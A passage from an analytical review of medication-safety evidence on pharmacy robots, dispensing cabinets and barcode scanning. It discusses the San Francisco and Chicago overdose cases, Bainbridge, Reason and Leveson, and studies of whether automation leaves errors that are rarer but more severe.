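An invented example shows how this could make failures worse while reducing the number of errors. Suppose 100 wrong orders reach a pharmacy, 10 of them absurdly large. Technicians stop eight of the absurdly large orders, fill all the others and make 100 small picking errors. A robot makes no picking errors and fills every order as written.

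| Errors that leave the pharmacy | Technicians | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Small picking errors | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong orders, moderate | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong orders, absurd | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 192 | 100 |

The robot nearly halves the total number of errors but sends out five times as many absurd doses. A study that counted only dispensing errors would record a fall from 100 to zero, because every remaining error came from the order. Most of the pharmacy studies that favor automation count errors in roughly this way, so their findings on picking could all be correct and still leave out the failures that the second view is about.

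The example also shows how a hospital can remove a check without knowing it. A technician's official task was to count out the right tablets, which the robot does better. Nobody had asked technicians to judge whether a dose was sensible, so nobody would have listed that among the things the hospital was giving up. Other informal safeguards were also lost. Seegert notes that a handwritten order would have given the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them, with no unit setting to get wrong. In an interview with PSNet, the patient safety site run by AHRQ, Wachter adds that a nurse with doubts used to tap the doctor on the shoulder, but the doctor may now be typing two floors away.

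In a 2019 near miss, a doctor who wanted 700 micrograms of zinc for a two-year-old ordered 700 milligrams, a thousand times too much, because the electronic template for intravenous feeding had milligrams as its fixed unit. The ordering software gave no warning. According to MDLinx's *Top 10 medication errors and hazards, according to medication safety group*, a pharmacist at the compounding pharmacy, where staff mix such feeds to order, noticed the large dose and queried it with the hospital. The software fault resembled the one in San Francisco, but this time someone who prepared the product looked at the amount and had the standing to question it.

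### Bainbridge's "ironies"

The general argument is thirty years older than the San Francisco case. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about factories and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and left people to deal with anything abnormal. She argued that this kind of automation can expand the problems of human error it is meant to remove.

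Bainbridge starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is not working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can copy out numbers without taking them in.

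If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, she writes, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Even an attentive operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The last part of the argument is that operators lose the skills they need when automation fails. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would lack that knowledge. When a machine fails, something unusual is probably happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggests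 regular periods of manual work or practice on a simulator, and says automatic systems should fail obviously.

Much of this fits the San Francisco case. A nurse can scan dozens of identical packets without thinking about the total. The overdose also did not look like a failure, because it arrived in sealed, official packets whose barcodes all worked. The comparison is weaker on timing, because Bainbridge's operators may have only minutes or seconds to take over a running process, whereas a nurse can leave tablets in a bin and telephone the pharmacy.

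Her point about lost skill is the hardest to support from this case. The nurse told Wachter that she "knew it was sort of weird" to give that dose. She was right, but she set her doubt aside because of the scan and the earlier approvals. Skeptical Scalpel believes most nurses in an earlier era would have balked at giving 38½ tablets, but offers no evidence for that. A pharmacist who approves orders on a screen and never handles the tablets may well lose a sense of what a normal dose looks like. To show this, researchers would need to compare how well pharmacists with and without regular practice handling tablets detect planted errors.

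### The Chicago infant

A second case, from 2010, involved a machine that mixes intravenous fluids. *Medication error case settles for $8.25 million prior to trial* (Rubin, Nash and Safran, 2012) describes a boy born at 24 weeks who weighed less than two pounds. CBS News' *Hospital Agrees To Pay $8.25M In Baby's Death From Overdose* identifies the hospital as Advocate Lutheran General in Park Ridge, a Chicago suburb. The boy had improved over 40 days of treatment and had just survived heart surgery when a doctor ordered an intravenous bag containing sodium chloride, or salt.

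Doctors at the hospital sent most orders to the pharmacy electronically, but the mixing machine, called a compounder, was not connected to that system. A technician had to retype the order and put information in the wrong field, according to AHCJ's *Baby's death illustrates how health IT can introduce complexity, error to system*, which summarizes a *Chicago Tribune* investigation. The compounder's automated alerts for dangerous doses were not active, and it made a bag with 60 times the sodium chloride that the doctor had ordered.

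Two chances to catch the mistake remained. The bag's first label correctly described its contents, but someone stuck a second label over it that showed only what the doctor had ordered, so a nurse who compared the visible label with the order would have found that they matched. Then a blood test showed an abnormally high sodium level. The resident who read it assumed the result was wrong and ordered another test, but did not mark it as urgent. Eight hours later, nobody had yet completed the second test, and the baby's heart stopped. He died, which makes this a Category I error on the NCC MERP index.

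Unlike the San Francisco overdose, this was a dispensing error, but the machine played a similar role. The technician made an ordinary typing mistake, and the compounder accurately mixed the lethal dose that resulted. Someone preparing the bag by hand would probably have had to draw up much larger amounts of concentrated salt solution than a two-pound baby could need, and might have stopped.

The inactive alerts are also a real example of Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm isn't working. But the case does not simply show that people should trust machines less, because the Chicago resident disbelieved a correct laboratory result, unlike the San Francisco nurse, who believed a computer that was confirming a mistake.

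### The defense of the machines

Defenders of the robot can answer that it worked correctly. The overdose began on the order screen, and the robot packed what a doctor and a pharmacist had approved. Fixing the badly designed screen would be a better safeguard than relying on a technician to notice a half-empty jar. Wachter largely agrees. In a passage that Carr quotes, he writes that many of the new gaps in hospital safety "weren't caused by the computer doing something wrong, per se" and attributes them to how busy people interact with new technology.

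This is a good defense of the robot but a weaker one of the whole automated system. That system also included the order screen, the alerts and the bedside scanner, and the screen's unit setting turned a correct number into a 38½-fold overdose.

The defense is stronger in the Chicago case, because the fatal slip happened in the one step the hospital had not automated. A direct link between the doctor's order and the compounder, like the one between prescription and robot in Sunderland, would have made the retyping unnecessary, so the death is partly an argument for more automation. The San Francisco case shows the risk of such a link, which also passes a wrong order straight through.

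People can also give absurd doses without a robot. In another case on PSNet, a doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, and the nurse misread it as 8,000 mg. The right dose needed four vials. The nurse collected 32 from three different dispensing machines and gave them in two intravenous bags, and the patient died within minutes of the infusion. Handling that many vials is supposed to alert people to an error, but it did not alert this nurse. Carr's statement that a pharmacist or technician "would almost certainly have noticed" the Septra order is therefore too confident. The second view depends only on the weaker claim that people stop absurd doses more often than a machine with no dose limit does, which the zinc case makes plausible.

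### Two cases and an unknown rate

The San Francisco and Chicago cases show that trained staff in well-equipped hospitals can pass an enormous overdose through several checks, and that a machine can prepare it exactly as instructed. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has counted how many other absurd orders reached such machines or how many of those someone stopped.

The cases also cannot show that automated failures are worse on average than manual ones. Writers chose them because they were dramatic, and Wachter calls his "the perfect case" for his argument, so comparing them with typical manual errors would be biased toward finding automated failures worse. Selection can also bias the comparison the other way, because some of the worst cases may never become public. Wachter doubts that UCSF would have let him write about the overdose if the boy had died.

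Wachter says hospitals throughout the country have seen similar events, but gives no count. The closest figure to a rate in his interviews comes from a study by Gordon Schiff's group of about 100,000 reported medication errors, 6% of which were attributed to technology. Wachter thinks this is probably too low, because a reviewer may not blame technology when a doctor misses a serious alert among dozens of trivial ones. Even an accurate percentage would not show whether technology-related errors did more harm than the rest.

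The studies that favor automation can't settle the matter either. Most are too small to rule out very rare errors, and those that count only dispensing errors would miss a wrong dose that matched its order.

### Wachter's case for better design

Wachter still wants hospitals to use the machines. When Lean Blog asked whether technology makes care safer overall, he answered "unambiguously yes", and he told PSNet that he would not go to a hospital without electronic records, computerized ordering or barcoding. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, he called doctors who want their paper binders back "crazy". In Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap* (2026), he was also optimistic about AI tools in health care but acknowledged their risks.

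Wachter complains that hospitals and software companies treat computerization as installing equipment. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care*, he contrasts this with Boeing, whose engineers sat behind pilots for thousands of hours of testing before releasing the 777's cockpit computer. A similar test of the order screen, with tired doctors changing real pediatric orders, might have exposed the problem with the unit setting. Wachter also wants staff to be able to halt a doubtful order without fear of punishment, which would have helped a new nurse on an unfamiliar ward.

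Seegert reports that UCSF changed its software and internal procedures after the overdose. The Chicago hospital kept its compounder, switched on the alerts and told pharmacists to check that each bag's contents matched its label before the bag left the pharmacy. It also required staff to repeat any suspect blood test immediately. Rubin and colleagues warn that a second check can become a "rubber stamp" for the first, and recommend making it as independent as possible.

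## The view that the surrounding workflow decides severity

The Chicago hospital kept the compounder that had mixed the fatal bag and changed the checks around it. People who hold the third view think this was the right response. They expect that people and machines will always make some mistakes, and argue that a mistake injures a patient only if every later safeguard also fails.

The best-known version of this view comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error* (2000), he compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the patient. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system and that can lie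 dormant for years. In Chicago, the technician's typing mistake was an active failure and the inactive alerts were a latent condition. Reason notes that the form of the next slip is hard to foresee, but a hospital can find and fix a latent condition before anyone is hurt.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, also looks beyond the individual mistake but rejects the idea that accidents come from a sequence of failures. In *Safety-III* (2026), she argues that accidents result from inadequate control over a hazard and can happen when no component has broken. She describes a hospital that introduced a new operation for which patients needed a certain drug beforehand. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and nobody told her about the change. The electronic record did not specify who was responsible, so everyone assumed someone else was giving it. The hospital had never created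 a safeguard for this task, and the omission happened three times before investigators traced the causes.

Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but it is safe to fire only in the desert. The San Francisco robot was also reliable but unsafe.

She considers eliminating the hazard the best remedy, for example by giving feeding tubes and drug lines connectors that don't fit each other. If that is impractical, the hospital should make the hazard rarer or, as a last resort, reduce its impact. She recommends combining prevention with a way to reverse the mistake before it does serious harm.

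### Lowering the chance of a wrong dose

The main US guidance on ward cabinets is ISMP's *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2019) and a 2021 guideline by Dorn, Cello and colleagues for the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP). The insurer MedPro combined advice from both in a 2025 checklist, *Reducing Risks Associated With Automated Dispensing Cabinets*.

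**Keeping concentrated drugs off wards** comes closest to eliminating a hazard. Assaf Harofeh Medical Center in Israel used to supply all its wards with concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if injected undiluted. Nurses diluted it themselves, and the hospital relied on separate cupboards and warning stickers to prevent mix-ups. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology as a tool* describes how the hospital changed its policy after analyzing what could go wrong. If the pharmacy supplies only diluted bags, a nurse cannot pick up the concentrate by mistake. But the pharmacy can still mix a bag wrongly, and ISMP (2024) warns that it is extremely hard for the person giving the drug to detect such errors.

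Locked single-drug drawers keep a nurse from reaching into the wrong bin. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2005) describes a nurse who needed Lopressor, which lowers blood pressure, but took Levophed, which raises it, from the next bin. A lock does not help if the nurse selects the wrong name on the screen. In one intensive care unit, staff confused diazepam, a sedative, with diltiazem, a heart drug, and the opening drawer seemed to confirm their choice. To reduce such mix-ups, ISMP's *Call to Action* recommends that nurses type at least five letters of a drug's name when the drug is not yet on the patient's list.

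**Pharmacist review before release** catches faults in the order. One item on MedPro's checklist is whether cabinets limit nurses to drugs a pharmacist has approved for the patient. One Pennsylvania patient received two doses of Zosyn, an antibiotic related to penicillin, before a pharmacist saw the order and noticed the patient's penicillin allergy. Review cannot stop a nurse from taking the wrong vial afterwards, and an override skips the review.

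**Dose limits** help catch extra zeros and wrong units. An infusion pump can compare the programmed rate with the hospital's limits for that drug, and ISMP wants hospitals to use this function for more than 95% of infusions. The pump will still accept a wrong dose that falls within the limits, or the wrong drug if its label matches the drug selected. Staff may also be able to dismiss a warning, as the doctor and pharmacist did in San Francisco.

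**Hard stops** remove that option. ISMP recommends one for methotrexate, which people with arthritis take once a week and which can kill them if taken daily. The order screen should default to weekly doses and block a daily order until someone verifies that the patient has a suitable cancer diagnosis. That prevents a doctor from ordering daily doses out of habit, but it can't stop a patient from misreading the instructions at home. ISMP says many of the injuries and deaths occurred after discharge. Hospitals also can't block every unusual order because, as Leveson points out, withholding treatment may be as dangerous as giving it.

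**Independent double checks** require two people to do the same check without knowing each other's result. According to ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, a nurse who holds up a syringe and asks a colleague to confirm that it contains 5 units of insulin has already influenced the colleague's answer. An independent check usually catches a random slip, such as a miscalculation, because the second person is unlikely to repeat it. It is less effective against a badly designed label, which can mislead both people.

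ISMP considers **bedside scanning** more reliable than a second person for confirming the drug, dose and patient, but says a second person may be the better check on pump settings and mixed-up lines. Scanning doesn't catch a wrong order or a wrong barcode label. In ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* (2026), respondents reported that staff did not always realize the scanner's beep meant only that it had read the code, not that the drug was right.

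### Limiting reach

With **single-dose packaging**, a nurse does not have to measure from a bulk bottle, and a mistake in preparing one packet affects only one dose. The packaging does not limit how many packets someone gives, and the San Francisco boy received his overdose in single-dose packets.

**Small ward stocks** limit how much of a drug is within reach. A nurse with an order for 1 g of calcium gluconate misread the vial and thought she needed ten vials when one was enough. The cabinet held only six, so she phoned a pharmacist at home to ask for more, and the call exposed the mistake. Accounts of this case, including the Pennsylvania advisory's, credit the limited stock. It helped mainly by making her talk to someone, since six vials were still enough for a sixfold overdose. The nurse in the fatal phenytoin case got around the same kind of limit by collecting vials from three machines.

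A stock limit can physically prevent an overdose only if everything in the drawer adds up to a safe dose and no other supply is nearby. Small stocks also help because doses in an overfilled drawer can flip into the next compartment, as ISMP Canada's *Safe Medication Practices* warns. But staff must refill the drawer more often, and each refill is another chance to put in the wrong drug. ASHP's minimum standard for hospital pharmacies says hospitals should, "whenever possible", limit quantities and container sizes that might endanger patients.

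**Recalling doses already sent** protects patients who have not yet received them. At one Pennsylvania hospital, a nurse found hydromorphone, which is several times more potent than morphine, in the morphine compartment. By then, two patients might already have received it. Elsewhere, staff took days to notice that tizanidine, a muscle relaxant, was in the compartment for the epilepsy drug tiagabine, and one patient received four wrong doses. Recall therefore depends on how quickly someone notices the error and whether the hospital knows where the doses went.

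Scanning every dose during restocking could have prevented both mix-ups. In ISMP's 2026 survey, 49% of respondents said this scanning was fully in place for their cabinets and 34% said it was not in place at all. Only 93 people responded. Most worked at hospitals with a medication safety officer, so the practice may be less common in hospitals overall.

### Limiting harm after the dose

**Monitoring** gives staff a chance to act before an injury becomes serious. It doesn't help if they disbelieve the result, as the Chicago resident did, or if the drug acts faster than they can respond. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* (2026) covers 440 incidents in critical care, where staff watch patients closely. The largest group, 149 incidents, involved the wrong concentration. None of these had serious consequences, four had moderate ones, and 109 had no known consequences.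 Close monitoring may explain some of this, but many of the errors may have been too small to do much damage. Comparing them with similar errors on ordinary wards would help separate the two explanations.

**Antidotes** can reverse some overdoses. For example, naloxone counteracts opioids, and flumazenil counteracts sedatives such as diazepam. ISMP has received reports of deaths and serious harm after delays in giving such drugs, so it wants them kept nearby, with standing instructions that let staff treat a patient without waiting for a doctor's order. Staff can't give an antidote if none exists for the drug, and they won't know to give one if nobody realizes that the patient has had an overdose.

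### The product rule for independent checks

Suppose a fraction e of doses start out wrong and pass through k checks, where check i misses a fraction mᵢ of the errors it receives. The fraction of doses that reach a patient with an error is

e × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

If the checks are independent, each check's miss rate is the same whether or not the earlier checks missed the error, so a hospital can measure the rates separately and multiply them. ISMP applies this rule when it says a double check that catches 95% of errors can cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%.

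In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 doses, 200 are wrong because a technician picked the wrong drug, and another 200 are wrong because a doctor ordered ten times the correct dose. Both groups then go through the same three checks.

| Check | Wrong drug: share missed | Errors left | Tenfold order: share missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | 200 | – | 200 |
| Pharmacist | 20% | 40 | 20% | 40 |
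| Second nurse | 50% | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| Bedside scan | 10% | 2 | 100% | 20 |

The scan misses every overdose because each one matches its order. Overdoses reach patients ten times as often as wrong drugs do, although both errors begin equally often and go through the same number of checks. The number of safeguards in a hospital is therefore a poor measure of its safety unless one also knows which faults each safeguard can detect.

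Skipping a check changes the result just as much. If nurses scan only half the doses, the scan misses 55% of wrong drugs (all of those in the unscanned half and 10% of those in the scanned half), and 11 reach patients instead of two. In *Nurses' perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, 25 of 52 operating-room nurses said they used the barcode for no more than two of every ten removals from the cabinet.

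Realistic miss rates are hard to find. In the studies that ISMP lists, double checks caught between 15% and 100% of errors. In one simulation, a second nurse with a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, and 80% when the checklist specifically prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Article on Double Checks* (2010) says the literature supports a reduction in errors of only about 30%, which means a miss rate of 70%, 14 times ISMP's 5%. A 2019 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that double checking reduces errors or harm, a conclusion that ISMP disputes in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*.

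Another simulation on ISMP's list allows a rough test of the rule. Nurses working alone caught 54% of wrong vials and 9% of wrong weight-based doses. The rule predicts that two nurses checking independently at those rates would catch 79% and 17%. In the simulation, double checks caught 100% and 33%. Working with a colleague may have made the nurses more careful, or the difference may have been chance. Checks that share a fault do worse than the rule predicts, so a hospital should treat the rule's prediction as an estimate and test the whole sequence with planted errors.

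### What the view predicts in advance

After any accident, an investigator can find something in the workflow to blame. Supporters of this view can blame weak checks when a nurse gives an overdose and credit strong checks when she stops it. An explanation that fits every outcome doesn't help anyone decide what to change, so supporters need to say beforehand what they expect to happen.

If the surrounding workflow decides severity, errors with more checks ahead of them should injure patients less often. The figures from Leape and colleagues do not support this. Staff caught far more ordering errors than administration errors, yet 32% of the errors in each group led to injury. Among errors that nobody caught, 61% of ordering errors and 32% of administration errors injured a patient.

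The study probably undercounted catches, so the true share of ordering errors that led to injury may be lower than 32%. The undercount does not affect the comparison between uncaught errors. The claim that workflow alone decides severity is too strong. The workflow helps determine whether an error reaches the patient, but the harm that follows also depends on the drug, the dose and the patient.

This view also predicts that a hospital can reduce severe harm by changing what happens after a mistake, even if staff make it just as often. The best test involves vincristine, a cancer drug that is meant to go into a vein and usually kills if injected into the spinal fluid. Some patients also need other drugs injected into the spine, and when all of them come in syringes, a doctor can pick up the wrong one. ISMP counts more than 130 cases worldwide of vincristine given by the wrong route, despite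 repeated warnings.

ISMP recommends supplying vincristine in a small infusion bag, which holds too much fluid for a spinal injection. Someone can still bring the wrong drug to the procedure, but can no longer inject it by habit. ISMP knows of no case in which a drug in this family was injected into the spine after a pharmacy supplied it in such a bag. This record relies on voluntary reports, and nobody has published how many bags hospitals have used, so it cannot be used to set an upper limit on the risk. A bag also looks different from a syringe, which probably makes the mix-up less common. Even so, supporters of this view could have predicted the result before any hospital made the change, and a single spinal injection from a bag would have been evidence against them.

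## Whether the errors that remain are more serious

If automation leaves more serious errors behind, studies that graded errors for potential harm before and after automation should show it. Few studies did this. In the most detailed one, *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, Poon, Cina and colleagues inspected 115,164 doses at the Boston pharmacy in 2003, before it introduced barcodes, and 253,984 in 2004, afterward. The pharmacy used barcodes differently for different drugs, so the study also compares three ways of using them, and their results differed widely.

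### Three ways of scanning

Staff loaded compact, commonly used drugs for the ward cabinets into the carousel, scanning one dose from each batch. When a ward needed more, the technician scanned one dose from the batch that came out.

Common drugs that were too bulky for the carousel, or that needed a refrigerator, stayed on ordinary shelves, which the pharmacy called the alternate zone. Technicians stocked these shelves and picked from them by hand, and they didn't scan the drugs when stocking them. If they took out ten bags of the same drug, the software required them to scan only one.

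Less common drugs for individual patients also came from hand-stocked shelves, but technicians had to scan every dose. In all three setups, a pharmacist still checked the finished work.

The researchers focused on the errors that a barcode should catch: wrong drug, wrong strength, wrong form and expired drug. The table shows the results for these targeted errors and for those that could have injured a patient.

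| Setup | Targeted errors | Potentially harmful errors | Harmful share compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves, every dose scanned | down 96% | down 97% (0.35% to 0.010% of doses) | about three-quarters |
| Carousel | down 93% | down 86% | about double |
| Shelves, one dose per batch scanned | down 60% | up 2.4-fold (0.068% to 0.16% of doses) | about six times |
| Whole pharmacy | down 85% (0.37% to 0.06% of doses) | down 74% (0.17% to 0.04% of doses) | about 1.7 times |

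The last column follows from the two before it:

new harmful share ÷ old harmful share = fraction of harmful errors left ÷ fraction of all errors left

With the carousel, 14% of the harmful errors and 7% of all targeted errors remained. A remaining error was therefore twice as likely to be harmful as an error under the old system. But so few errors remained that the risk from each dose fell to about a seventh of what it had been.

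The alternate zone is different because the number of doses that could have injured someone rose, from 68 to 160 per 100,000. In *Study shows efficacy of bar-code usage* (2007), Poon explains that wards also return drugs to the pharmacy, such as an antibiotic that a patient no longer needs. If someone puts it back on the wrong shelf, a later batch of ten bags may contain one wrong bag, and a single scan has only a one-in-ten chance of checking that bag.

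That explains why scanning one bag missed errors, but not why there were more dangerous errors than before, since scanning does not cause staff to stock the wrong bag. Poon and colleagues suspected that staff relied too much on the technology, although they did not measure how carefully staff looked. They also found that some technicians pasted in a barcode number when a label would not scan, and that technicians carrying several drugs at once could mix them up after scanning. The pharmacy disabled pasting and limited technicians to one order per trip. It also began working with the software company to require a scan of every dose. The researchers believed these changes made the process more reliable, but the study had ended by then.

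Their main advice is to scan every dose. In the abstract they say that this was done at the carousel too, but in describing the method they say that carousel staff scanned one dose per batch, as staff in the alternate zone did. Unlike the alternate zone, the carousel had a scan at loading and a machine that directed the technician to the right place. So both the carousel and scanning every dose worked, but scanning every dose was better at removing dangerous errors.

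The alternate zone also had a 13.5-fold rise in potentially harmful errors of kinds that barcodes were never meant to catch. Staff had failed to attach labels warning against giving medium-strength potassium chloride through a peripheral vein, usually a small one in the arm.

### How definitions change the harmful share

Part of the rise in the harmful share comes from how the researchers classified errors. They counted expired drugs as errors with no potential for harm, and the barcodes eliminated those errors. Removing harmless errors raises the harmful share even if the number of harmful ones stays the same. Suppose a pharmacy makes 100 errors, of which 40 involve expired drugs, 30 are harmless for other reasons and 30 could cause harm. A scanner that stops only the expired drugs leaves 60 errors, including the same 30 that could cause harm, so the harmful share rises from 30% to 50%.

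In Boston, the harmful share of targeted errors rose from about 46% to nearly 80% across the whole pharmacy. Expired drugs could explain that entire rise if they made up about two-fifths of the targeted errors at the start. But they cannot explain why the number of dangerous doses rose in the alternate zone.

The result even reverses when the count includes every dispensing error, not just those that a barcode should catch. Total errors fell by 36%, from 0.88% to 0.57% of doses, while all potentially harmful errors fell by 63%, so the share of errors that were potentially harmful dropped by about 40%. Most of the errors added by this broader count were wrong quantities, which barcodes did little to prevent in the carousel and the alternate zone. Under the rules, these also counted as harmless, on the assumption that a nurse can count tablets correctly.

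A supporter of the second view could therefore correctly quote the Boston study as showing that the typical error became much more dangerous, and a supporter of the first could correctly quote it as showing the opposite. The number of dangerous errors per dose is a better measure because it does not depend on how many harmless errors someone chose to count.

### The most dangerous errors

The evidence for the second view is stronger when dangerous errors are compared only with one another, which avoids the problem of the harmless ones. Among the targeted errors in Boston, the new system helped less as the potential harm increased. Errors with significant potential harm fell by 86% and those with serious potential harm by 54%, but life-threatening ones became 2.8 times as common.

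Cina's group found 249 potentially harmful errors in its earlier inspection. Applying the barcode study's changes to that mix gives a rough estimate of what would have remained.

| Potential harm | Before barcodes | After barcodes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant or unrated | 177 | 25 |
| Serious | 70 | 32 |
| Life-threatening | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 249 | 63 |

The estimated total falls by 75%, close to the 74% the study reported, so the starting mix is probably about right. Errors that were at least serious fell from 72 to 38 but rose from 29% to 60% of the total. The four additional life-threatening errors would cancel out the benefit only if each mattered as much as roughly 40 significant errors and 10 serious ones together. Whether each does depends on how often such an error would have killed someone, which the study could not measure.

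The increase in life-threatening errors is also uncertain. The researchers found 13 after the change, compared with two that Cina's group found in about half as many doses. If the true rate had stayed the same and all 15 errors were unrelated, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 18. Such a split would be more likely if some errors were related, and they may have been, because technicians often picked several doses of a drug together and one mix-up could produce several wrong doses.

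Still, all 13 occurred in the alternate zone, which had no scan at stocking and no requirement to scan every dose. They involved high-risk intravenous drugs, including the blood thinner heparin and either dopamine or dobutamine, two heart stimulants (the abstract names one and the results section names the other). Bags of intravenous drugs are bulky and some need refrigeration, so the pharmacy had used its weakest check for a group of drugs that are especially dangerous to mix up. This fits the second view's prediction of rarer but worse failures, but it also fits the third view, because the same barcodes worked well where the pharmacy had arranged the scanning differently.

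Patients were probably safer under all three setups. Poon told the 2007 interviewer that the system was preventing about 6,000 potentially harmful errors a year. According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, a later cost analysis estimated that it prevented 517 injuries a year. The two estimates imply that about one in 12 of the potentially harmful errors would have injured someone.

### Severity on the wards

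A Dutch study, *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration errors* (Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues, 2021), found the opposite of what the second view predicts. The researchers followed nurses on six wards of a university hospital in Rotterdam before and after it introduced bedside scanning and a robot that packs single doses. They graded the harm each error could have caused on the NCC MERP letter scale, and counted grade E or above as potentially harmful.

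| Potential severity | Before (1,490 doses) | After (1,630 doses) |
|---|---|---|
| C, no harm | 173 | 209 |
| D, needs monitoring or treatment to prevent harm | 99 | 58 |
| E, temporary harm | 35 | 5 |
| F, longer hospital stay | 7 | 0 |
| H, life support needed | 2 | 0 |
| All errors | 316 | 272 |

The total number of errors barely changed, but potentially harmful errors fell from 44 to 5, or from 14% of all errors to under 2%. All five involved drugs that the nurse had not scanned. Many of the remaining errors were ones a scanner cannot detect, such as giving an injection or infusion too fast, which rose from 51 cases to 83.

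Something other than the robot and the scanner may have caused some of the improvement. Cases in which nurses combined incompatible intravenous drugs fell from 21 to 3, although the robot mainly packed oral drugs and the scanner did not check for incompatibility. The study had no comparison wards, and the two periods were more than a year and a half apart. Still, the fall in potentially harmful errors is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

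The bedside scanning study by Poon, Keohane and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Based on its reported rates, the harmful share of errors fell from 27% to 24%.

The Grenoble trial by Chapuis and colleagues is the main ward study in which automation reduced errors overall but not those that caused harm. *Automated drug dispensing system reduces medication errors in an intensive care setting* (2010) describes two intensive care units, one of which the researchers chose at random to receive a dispensing cabinet. Errors fell from 20.4% to 13.5% of opportunities in that unit, and from 19.3% to 18.6% in the other. This comparison makes the overall reduction more convincing than one from a before-and-after study. The cabinet mainly reduced mistakes in preparing drugs. An expert committee graded most of the errors as category C.

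That last result could mean that cabinets prevent only minor errors, but the trial was too small to tell. It covered 1,476 drugs. If these were spread evenly over the two units and the two periods, each group had about 370 drugs and, at an error rate of 20%, about 75 errors. If a tenth of those did harm, halving the harmful errors would have reduced them only from seven or eight to three or four. The finding is a reason not to assume that harm falls along with errors, but it is weak evidence that the remaining errors are worse and no evidence that harm increased.

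Later summaries can omit the trial's finding on harm. For example, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* lists the drop in errors and the nurses' approval as benefits in its entry on the trial, but leaves out that finding.

Studies in which staff found no harm, like the one in Taiwan, provide even less evidence about severity. In *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units*, errors with drugs kept in the cabinets fell from 15 to 6, and all were graded B, C or D.

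### What people and machines get wrong

People who fill prescriptions by hand mostly confuse one product with another. *Using Barcode Technology to Improve Medication Safety* (Gandhi, Poon and colleagues, 2007) reports that 36% of the potentially harmful errors Boston's pharmacists missed before barcodes were introduced involved the wrong drug, 35% the wrong strength and 21% the wrong form. In Taiwan, wrong drugs and wrong doses made up 82% of reported dispensing errors before automation, according to *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*.

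A larger share of robots' errors than of staff errors involves the wrong number of doses. In *Study of the reduction in the rate of dispensing errors*, Massé, Vitale and colleagues (2014) checked 10,202 single doses before they left the pharmacy of a hospital in Toulouse, France. The robot prepared 9,437 of them and made 8 errors (0.08%), while staff prepared 765 and made 5 (0.65%). Five of the robot's errors were missing doses, two were extra doses and one was a damaged dose. Staff damaged two doses, added two extra ones and supplied one in the wrong form.

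Neither the robot nor the staff supplied a wrong drug, and only the robot left doses out. But at the robot's rate, the staff would have missed an average of only 0.4 doses in 765, so their missing none is weak evidence that they omit doses less often. The summary mentions 17 errors, while the table lists 13. The difference may be the four errors that staff caught while adding drugs by hand.

A larger collection of errors comes from the Dutch national registry of medication incidents. Cheung, van den Bemt and colleagues (2014), in *Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals*, searched it for incidents involving robots that put all the tablets a patient takes at one time into a labelled bag. A roll of bags lasts a patient one or two weeks. The registry received 15,113 reports between January 2012 and February 2013, and 268 (1.8%) concerned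 these bags.

| What happened to the patient | Community pharmacies | Hospitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error did not reach the patient | 88 | 26 | 114 |
| No discomfort | 98 | 7 | 105 |
| Minimal or mild harm | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| Serious temporary harm | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Permanent harm or death | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Of the 145 errors in the Dutch reports that reached a patient and had a known outcome, 40 (28%) caused some harm. This figure cannot be compared with the 23.5% of missed errors that the Boston panel considered dangerous, because the panel judged what could have happened, based on inspected doses, while the Dutch staff said what did happen in cases they chose to report.

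Voluntary reporting probably makes the bags look more harmful than they were, because people are more likely to report an error that hurt someone. But staff could file each report only once, so the reports may have missed harm that appeared later. The grades were also loose. Of the three community pharmacy cases graded as serious harm, one involved a patient who went into hospital, but another involved only signs of dizziness. No one knows how many bags the robots filled in that time, so the registry cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

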